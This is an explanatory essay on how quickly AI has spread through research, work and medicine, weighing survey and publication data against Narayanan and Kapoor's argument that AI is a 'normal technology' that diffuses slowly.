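Researchers have been measuring the spread of AI while it happens, so there is far more evidence about its early years than about those of X-rays or PCR. Estimates vary widely. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found AI among the research methods of about 4 per cent of health science papers from 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, almost 90 per cent of papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, showed signs that a language model had helped to write or edit them. Both figures could be right, since the first covers only papers that used AI to collect or analyse data, while the second includes any paper in which a chatbot edited even a paragraph.

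"AI" also covers tools with different histories. The dates below, except those for AlphaFold, come from *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of successive waves of AI in 4.8 million papers.

| Tool | Underlying method | General availability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1980s | 2015, with the free software TensorFlow | about 30 years |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | July 2021 | less than a year |
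| General-purpose language models | 2017 | November 2022, with ChatGPT | about 5 years |

The starting dates are debatable. AlphaFold's developers built on decades of work on neural networks and half a century of deposits in the Protein Data Bank, so its gap looks short. Deep learning's gap looks long because, for much of that time, computers were too slow and large datasets were too rare.

### Deep learning in data-rich fields

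Deep learning trains a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units, by adjusting it until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples. In 2012 a deep neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This gave researchers with large numbers of images or measurements a good reason to try the method, but they also needed powerful graphics chips and someone who knew how to set up and train a network. TensorFlow and similar packages supplied ready-made parts from 2015. Users still had many technical choices to make, and most successful projects involved a computer scientist or researchers who had spent a long time learning the methods.

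To find out how many researchers used AI, Castro-Torres and colleagues used a language model to find the sentences about methods in the abstracts of about 228 million works published since 1960, and to classify whether any of the methods were AI. The table gives the share of works that used AI in 2024, among those that reported any method.

| Domain | Works using AI | A leading field |
|---|---|---|
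| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% |

In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about 1 per cent in the 1990s and began to rise rapidly around 2015. The rise began about a year later in the other domains. In ecology, education, and the arts and humanities, the share was still below 1 per cent in 2024.

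These figures are too low, because many authors don't mention their methods in the abstract. When Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI in 2.1 per cent of the abstracts but 7.6 per cent of the full texts. The true share for science as a whole probably lies between their main estimates and what a full-text search would find, since *PLOS ONE* publishes an unusually large amount of quantitative work and nobody checked the full-text results for false positives.

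The same check suggests that AI use grew more slowly than the abstracts indicate. From the period up to 2019 to 2020–2024, the share of *PLOS ONE* papers using AI rose about fourfold in abstracts (from 1.1 to 4.6 per cent) but only about twofold in full texts (from 5.6 to 12.4 per cent). Some of the apparent growth therefore came from authors becoming more willing to mention their use of AI in abstracts.

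Counting papers that mention AI gives higher figures. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched abstracts for AI terms and found them in nearly 9 per cent of papers from 2022, about thirteen times the share in 1985. Their count includes philosophy papers on the ethics of AI. They also found that AI papers had spread across more of each field's journals. But as AI became more common in a field, the field's AI papers became more like computer science papers and less like the rest of the field.

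AI tools also tended to stay in the subfields where researchers had built them. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) mapped 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, of which about 3 per cent mentioned AI. Researchers used AI most in work on diseases such as Alzheimer's, but the tools rarely spread through citations from one part of neuroscience to another. A network trained on one kind of brain scan may be useless for other kinds of data, so researchers in each subfield partly had to start again, as breeders of hybrid corn did in each new district.

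### AlphaFold

The company DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Earlier computer predictions had only limited success, as Jedlička (2026) notes in *Quo Vadis?*. AlphaFold 2 won an international prediction contest in late 2020 with results that were often nearly as accurate as those from experiments.

DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 method and program in July 2021. That month, it and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later the database had more than 200 million, covering nearly every catalogued protein sequence.

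Adoption took little effort because DeepMind had already done the computing. A biologist could look up a protein in a web browser and open the result in the software already used for experimental structures. Most users never needed to run the program or know how it worked.

When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, it said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used the tool. That is a very large number for a specialised tool after little more than three years, but it includes everyone who had ever used AlphaFold, so it does not measure how many biologists use it routinely.

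AlphaFold has not made experiments unnecessary. Researchers deposited a record number of experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank in 2025, four years after its predictions became available. AlphaFold may have made some of that work easier, since crystallographers can use a predicted shape as the starting point for molecular replacement when no similar structure is known.

### Language models among researchers

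ChatGPT took even less preparation to use than AlphaFold, and it was useful in every field. Anyone with a web browser could ask it to edit a paragraph, write a program or summarise a paper.

The most quoted figure on researchers' use of AI comes from the publisher Wiley, which surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* reported that 84 per cent used AI tools, up from 57 per cent in 2024. A smaller share, 62 per cent, used AI specifically for research and publication tasks, up from 45 per cent.

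| Survey | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | August 2025 | Any use of AI tools | 84% |
| Wiley | August 2025 | Use for research and publication tasks | 62% |
| Springer Nature | March 2026 | Frequent use for gathering information and editing | nearly 50% |
| US policy researchers | April to May 2026 | Use for research or analysis in the past year | 84% |
| US policy researchers | April to May 2026 | Use at least once a week | nearly two thirds |
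| US policy researchers | April to May 2026 | Daily use | a third |

The last three rows are from 322 members of an American association for public policy research, whose answers PolicyViz (2026) summarised. The group is small, but its answers show how much the wording of a question matters. The figure is 84 per cent for use in the past year and 33 per cent for daily use. People interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would inflate all of these figures.

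Springer Nature, another publisher, received 10,480 survey responses from 117 countries. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports frequent use by about 48 per cent of researchers with less than three years' experience and 34 per cent of those with 20 years or more. If these percentages and the overall figure of nearly 50 per cent measure the same thing, mid-career researchers must use AI at least as much as beginners do. That would fit the finding that mid-status scientists adopted mutagenesis kits first, though career stage and status are not the same.

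Institutions have adopted AI more slowly than individual researchers. Only 11 per cent of Springer Nature's respondents had institutional funding for their main AI tool. In Wiley's survey, 57 per cent said a lack of guidelines and training held them back. Researchers became less impressed with AI as they gained experience. In 2024 they thought AI already outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but a year later they thought it did so in less than a third.

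Surveys depend on what people admit to. Researchers can instead look for traces in their writing, such as words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* uses this approach and estimates almost 90 per cent. It also cites a different analysis of marker words, by Siler, that found 57 per cent for 2025. Much of the gap may be due to method, because authors who carefully edit the chatbot's text leave few traces, and each method adjusts for them differently.

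*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) estimates that AI wrote an average of 19 per cent of the text in PubMed Central papers in 2025. The estimate for 2021 was 5 per cent, but ChatGPT did not exist then, so the detector was probably mistaking some human writing for AI. Subtracting that error leaves about 14 per cent. Most biomedical authors probably now use a language model on their papers, with the model writing a modest share of the words.

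AI use varies by field and type of document. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied an AI-text detector to summaries of projects that won Japanese government grants for the 2026 financial year, and classified about 20 per cent as AI-generated. The share was about 25 per cent in computing-related fields and 10 per cent in mathematics and physics.

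*This Time Is Different* argues that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has spread through science at unprecedented speed because scientists need so little else to use it. The number of papers on generative AI grew by 33 to 69 per cent a year, depending on the starting year, compared with 12.5 to 18 per cent for deep learning. Generative AI papers therefore doubled every 1.3 to 2.4 years, and deep learning papers every 4 to 6.

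But the count includes any paper with a relevant term in its title or abstract. Of 113,450 generative AI papers, only 16,674 were about ready-made tools such as ChatGPT, and 84,367 were about the underlying algorithms, which still require expertise. The surveys are better evidence that easy access sped up adoption, because a biologist who uses ChatGPT to fix a program has no reason to mention it in an abstract.

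### Language models among the public

The best figures for the general population come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job and outside work. The table draws on their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026), and the latest results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

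| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | |
| Share of all working hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of all working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

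AI use at work fell by almost five percentage points between May and August 2026. About 3,500 employed people answer each survey, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. Summer holidays or a change in who took part could explain some of it. One quarter of data is not enough to show that adoption has peaked.

The share of working hours spent using AI is much lower than the share of workers who use it. If people who use AI for their job work the same hours as everyone else, the August figures imply that they use it for about 13 per cent of their working time, or just over five hours in a 40-hour week. They estimate that it saves them about two hours a week, but they may not know how long a task would have taken without it.

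Daily use was also much less common than occasional use, at least early on. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that in late 2024, 27 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 per cent had used it every workday.

Some people in almost every kind of job use AI, but in most jobs many don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which they used AI for. Adoption was above 20 per cent in four in five occupations but above 70 per cent in only one in six, and no single task reached 70 per cent. People who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks. They may have learned as they went, or the keenest people may have started first.

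According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. The comparison favours AI, because employers had to buy personal computers, while workers can open a chatbot on the computers already on their desks.

Firms report much less AI use than workers do. In a government survey, about 18 per cent of American businesses used AI at the end of 2025, whereas 41 per cent of workers said in November that they used it (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Most businesses are small, and managers may not know what employees do on their own accounts. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has so far had a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes.

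### AI against statistics and simulation

Whether AI improves research depends partly on what it replaces. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected 2,507 comparisons of AI with another method from papers published between 2000 and early 2025. The other method was either traditional statistics, such as logistic regression, or scientific computing, such as a simulation based on the laws of physics. Each comparison tested both methods on the same task and data, and reported how well they performed and how much computing they needed.

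| Result for AI | Compared with statistics | Compared with scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

Compared with statistical methods, AI usually did better but needed about ten times as much computing on average. Compared with simulations, it needed about 600 times less computing on average and did better in slightly less than half the cases. In one comparison, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational waves about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but with an average error of 22 per cent rather than 18. That trade-off could suit someone who wants quick first estimates for thousands of signals and be wrong for someone studying a single important event.

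AI has improved mainly relative to simulations. It was both better and cheaper than simulations in 22 per cent of comparisons before 2012 and in 49.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024. In comparisons with statistical methods, the share in which AI was both worse and more expensive has stayed at about 22 per cent since 2016.

These results are probably biased in AI's favor. Many such comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new AI method, and researchers have much more reason to tune their own method carefully than the older one. They may also leave failures unpublished. Even so, AI did worse than statistical methods on both counts in nearly a quarter of the published cases.

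Results also varied by field. AI was both better and cheaper in 38 per cent of comparisons in the earth and space sciences, but in only 8 per cent in the life sciences. In engineering, it was worse and more expensive in 39 per cent of comparisons. Much of the low figure for the life sciences is explained by the fact that researchers there mostly compare AI with statistical methods, which are already cheap. The choice of comparison does not explain all the differences between fields, however. Researchers in the physical modelling sciences compare AI with almost the same mix of methods as those in the earth and space sciences, yet AI was better and cheaper in only 22 per cent of their comparisons.

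### More papers, on fewer topics

Authors who use language models publish more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports increases of 24 to 89 per cent, depending on the field and the author's background. The study identified users by running a detector on their abstracts, so prolific authors had more chances to be counted as users. But *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* compared heavy and light users who had been about equally productive before 2023, and the heavy users published more afterwards. AI probably caused some of the increase, though people who planned to write more may also have adopted it sooner.

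The evidence on originality covers older kinds of AI as well as chatbots. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million papers for creativity, which they define as novelty combined with citations. Their measures of novelty included how unusually a paper combined earlier knowledge and whether it introduced new phrases. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. Researchers who applied existing AI tools did best at combining knowledge in new ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

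Citations are a doubtful part of this measure because AI is fashionable. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in nearly every field, AI papers were more likely than others to be cited at least once within three years, an advantage they call unwarranted. Ding and colleagues also excluded retracted papers, which removes some of AI's worst failures from the sample.

AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI papers is about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers, according to Castro-Torres and colleagues. This is compatible with the results on novelty, because a paper can combine ideas in an unusual way and still be about the same few problems as everyone else's, presumably the ones with plenty of data.

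Retractions are a more worrying sign. After allowing for year, language and type of publication, Castro-Torres and colleagues found higher retraction rates for AI papers in every field of the social sciences and humanities, and in nearly every health field. Dentistry had one of the smaller gaps, with rates of 0.92 per 1,000 for AI papers and 0.44 for comparison papers. In education, the rate for AI papers was 12.3 per 1,000. The pattern mostly did not hold in the physical sciences and engineering, where AI papers had the highest rate in only 4 of 17 fields.

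One explanation is that researchers who borrow AI methods often don't know how to check them, unlike those who build them. Another is that people who fabricate papers choose fashionable subjects. Retraction rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, and even at 12.3 retractions per 1,000 papers, nearly 99 per cent have not been retracted.

AI may also be changing how research teams divide their work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers that list what each author did. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in new teams. Teams whose members had all worked together before mostly carried on as they were, much as factory owners with working steam shafts did. The papers do not record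 who used AI, however, so something else that changed after 2022 could be responsible.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics seemed an unlikely field for AI to change suddenly. It was the only field in which Castro-Torres and colleagues found no exponential growth in AI use by 2024. Mathematicians were also slow to write with AI. Jedlička cites an estimate for September 2024 that AI had helped write about 9 per cent of mathematics papers, compared with 22 per cent in computer science.

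In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent.

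On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

Mathematics avoided several things that slow down other fields, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or factory. Mathematicians had also spent years building Lean and its library of checked results, so the tools needed to check the AI's proofs were ready before the AI was. Without them, a proof of 17 million lines would have been worthless, because nobody could have checked it by hand.

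AI produced these results while many mathematicians had hardly begun to use it. A few people at AI companies did much of this work with models unavailable to outsiders, so the results are evidence of what AI can do but only weak evidence of how widely mathematicians have adopted it.

It still affected the rest of the profession. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and recent PhDs, almost all before the October release. About 70 per cent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

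### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters, by contrast, adopted AI in their daily work. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to Agence France-Presse (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which can give cities an extra day to decide whether to evacuate.

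In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The 30 per cent is the largest advantage at any forecast range and comes from part of one season, so the usual advantage may be smaller.

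Weather forecasters could adopt AI quickly because it fitted into their existing work. They already compared several computer models before issuing a forecast, so adding an AI model changed their routine little. Developers could train the models on decades of weather records. Most importantly, forecasters could check each forecast against the actual weather within days. Hospitals in 1900 had no comparable way to find out whether an X-ray had improved a patient's treatment.

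### Checking as a bottleneck

In much of research, checking still depends on people with limited time, and AI has made it harder for them to decide what deserves attention. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that complex writing used to go with better papers, but the relationship has reversed among papers written with AI. Editors can no longer take polished prose as a sign of careful work. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* points to a rise in references to papers that do not exist, which suggests that some authors do not check AI output.

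Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal reviews them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more papers that were thin and narrow in scope. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month. The limit could not stop growth from new or occasional authors, because it affects only people who submit more than two papers a month.

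STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665, despite a limit of five per author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

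## Whether history suggests that AI will spread slowly

Some argue that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, and editors who cannot keep up with AI-written papers are one example. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would transform economies and societies over decades, though they presented this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

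### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion, the last stage in the usual sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, into two stages. In a World Bank talk with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said that each stage has its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
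| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable results, and the work of fitting a model to a real task |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning to use the product, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so the limit on methods matters least to their case, which rests on the other three limits.

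A model that does well in tests may still make a poor product. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. Reliability is a separate problem. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, which a firm could safely hand over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30 per cent of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan (2026) points out in *What will be left for us to work on?* that benchmarks usually give both agents the same score.

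Slow adoption also holds back the technology, because developers need to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes a related point, that much of the knowledge inside firms is secret or unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text. Physicists in the 1970s similarly couldn't learn to build a laser from published papers.

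Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan said in July 2026 that it takes decades and had not really begun for AI, even in software, where people adopted it early. The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and Narayanan says it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange the building and the work. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam power also came slowly, appearing only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

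The four stages are a good reason to expect AI's effects to lag behind its abilities, but they can't be used to estimate the length of the lag. The figure of "decades" comes from the historical comparison, so it matters what caused the delay in the factories. As David argued, firms waited partly because their old factories still worked. A firm that reorganises around AI rarely has to demolish anything, so this part of the delay should be shorter. People also needed time to learn how to design the new factories, which has a closer parallel with AI.

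### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. The healthcare software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

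The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members expect AI to start improving itself within ten years. They consider the sepsis tool and others like it outdated examples from the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a system, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor today can describe a treatment plan to a chatbot and ask what is missing, without anyone's permission. In their view, the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, so the behaviour of the most cautious is little evidence of its speed. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

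Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Most doctors in the survey used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is too wide for both figures to describe the same behaviour. "Clinical decisions" may include looking up a dose, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of doctor. Neither figure shows how often AI changed a doctor's choice of treatment.

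Whether to study cautious or aggressive adopters depends partly on what one wants to forecast, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out in a conversation with Narayanan (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts determine when the last job changes, but the first very large effects could come from a few users who face no such restraint, including criminals. Cotra worries most about AI companies that use AI mainly to develop better AI, since outsiders might see little until late. Narayanan expects the effect on everyone else to be gradual whatever happens inside those companies.

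### What a tenfold speed-up does to a whole project

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a similar case about biomedical research. AI helps with reading, forming hypotheses, analysing data and editing, but in most projects these were never the slowest steps. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most proposals fail the first time. Researchers need years to recruit patients for a clinical study and many months to breed mice with the right genes. Committees have to approve work on people and animals, and revisions for peer review can take years.

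Engineers call the underlying principle Amdahl's law. If AI affects a share p of a project's time and makes that part s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI makes the work in 30 of them go ten times as fast. Those 30 weeks shrink to 3 and the other 70 don't change, so the project now takes 73 weeks, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

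| Share of the time AI affects | Whole project, if AI is ten times faster | Whole project, if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as fast | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Blekhman uses an illustrative figure of 5 per cent for the share of work spent reviewing literature and generating hypotheses. This excludes data analysis and writing. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

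A far better AI hardly changes the result within the 30 per cent row, but moving down the table changes it a great deal, so a forecast depends mostly on whether AI or anything else can shorten the slow steps. Blekhman describes how Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules uses AI to design drugs. The company also built its own mouse facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that thinking was never the bottleneck. It also suggests that a company with enough money and a strong motive can remove some institutional delays quickly, though trials in patients would be much harder to shorten.

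The formula could understate AI's effect in two ways. First, it assumes that a project needs as many experiments as before. If AI chose experiments well enough to cut the other 70 weeks to 35, the project would take 38 weeks and go 2.6 times as fast. Second, the formula measures how long one project takes, not how much a scientist gets done. Someone waiting for a grant or a colony of mice can work on something else, so a laboratory might complete more projects without finishing any much sooner.

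### Networks, updates and tools that adapt themselves

Critics of the slow forecast make three arguments that apply across professions. The simplest is that users don't need new power stations, cables or machines to adopt AI. Jain (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Adoption*, contrasts AI with steam, electricity and computers on these grounds and concludes that it can spread faster than any of them because it is digital and runs in the cloud. Millions of people can use a new model on the day a company releases it.

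Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Instant delivery removes one obstacle, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest that it feels much faster because people now have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it, whereas the price of a personal computer used to delay that decision for years. Their best evidence is the low use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

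This example is weaker since the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which picked the model for the user. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. A new default setting quickly removed much of an obstacle that had looked like slow-changing human habit. Hospitals in 1900 had no equivalent. Many other habits are harder to change this way, because no software setting decides how a laboratory plans its experiments.

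AI also improves while it spreads. Electric motors did too, but a factory owner had to buy the better motor, while chatbot users get the better model without doing anything. The AI Futures Project applies this to self-driving cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't require decades of practice. Current AI needs more examples than a person does, but that could change. This is a good answer to the claim that learning from the real world must be slow. Faster learning would do less to speed up approval, because a regulator would want a long record of safe driving even from a car that had learned quickly.

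The most important reply is that the last and slowest stage, redesigning work around the new tool, might get shorter as AI improves. With earlier tools, people had to do the redesigning. A sufficiently capable AI might take a job as it stands, much as a new colleague does, or redesign the work itself. *Lab vs. Life* adds that early adopters might then win business from cautious rivals, and compares them to Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. If this is right, electrification is a poor guide, because electric motors could not redesign factories.

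Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many bottlenecks lie outside any AI system, so improving the system cannot remove them. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. An AI could draft the plan for a new system in an hour, but legislators would still have to fund it and controllers would have to trust it. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help there by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that assumes the capability in dispute. The idea of AI adapting itself is most convincing inside a single firm that controls its own work, and much weaker where regulators, courts and competitors all have to agree.

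### Predictions against the evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is unusually hard to refute with news about AI's abilities, because it is a forecast about AI's use. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. They also call the thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share its view of cause and effect. But a near-tautology doesn't help predict whether a transformation will take five years or fifty. The fair test is whether AI use and its effects are growing as slowly as they predicted.

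By that test they have done fairly well. Generative AI's share of American working hours was only about one percentage point higher in August 2026 than in late 2024, and its effect on national productivity is still small. Narayanan's group found that, across models released over about 24 months, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply. The group chose its own measures, but the result helps explain why firms supervise AI so closely.

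Radiology gives more ambiguous support to the view that AI will spread slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. This counts against the prediction that AI would replace radiologists. But 250 models in one hospital system within a decade is rapid adoption for a field where errors are dangerous, so the example does not show that AI spread slowly.

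Hurricane forecasting fits the theory less well. Lives depend on the forecasts, yet the US National Hurricane Center adopted AI quickly, largely because it could soon check the results. The danger of errors therefore does not always delay adoption. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the Center's forecasters kept control of the final forecast.

AI had already improved weather forecasts a few days ahead, the range that people use, when Narayanan argued in July 2026 that people are already close to the limits of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks. His example was that AI will never predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. He is right about forecasts a year ahead, but shorter-range forecasts still had room to improve. The critic oliviahelens (2026) makes a similar argument from protein structures in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, according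 to which earlier prediction methods had plateaued at around 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90.

In the July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, and he treated results on Erdős's problems as narrow exceptions. Four months later, Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, which contradicts that claim. The proof does fit Narayanan's expectation that AI would do best where answers can be verified, as they can be in mathematics.

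The mathematical results also cast doubt on the premise that AI has effects only when people deploy it. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a model that the public could not use. If the company's own use counts as deployment, then a handful of people can affect a whole profession by deploying AI, and how quickly ordinary mathematicians learn to use it matters much less.

Narayanan has said he would change his mind if AI carried skills learned in games and simulations over to messy real tasks, or if AI companies gave their own systems broad authority, including over purchasing and large sums of money. There is partial evidence of the second. According to oliviahelens, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, though writing code under supervision is well short of managing a team or a budget. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence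 from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### The fastest technology ever?

The AI Futures Project says AI is apparently "the fastest-spreading technology ever". The usual evidence is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Netflix and others. Narayanan and Kapoor object to almost everything about the chart. Social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix began as a paid service with a limited catalogue. The chart also leaves out Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads later turned out to be something of a failure. ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month at first, but it apparently took another year to go from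 100 to 200 million, an average of around 8 million a month.

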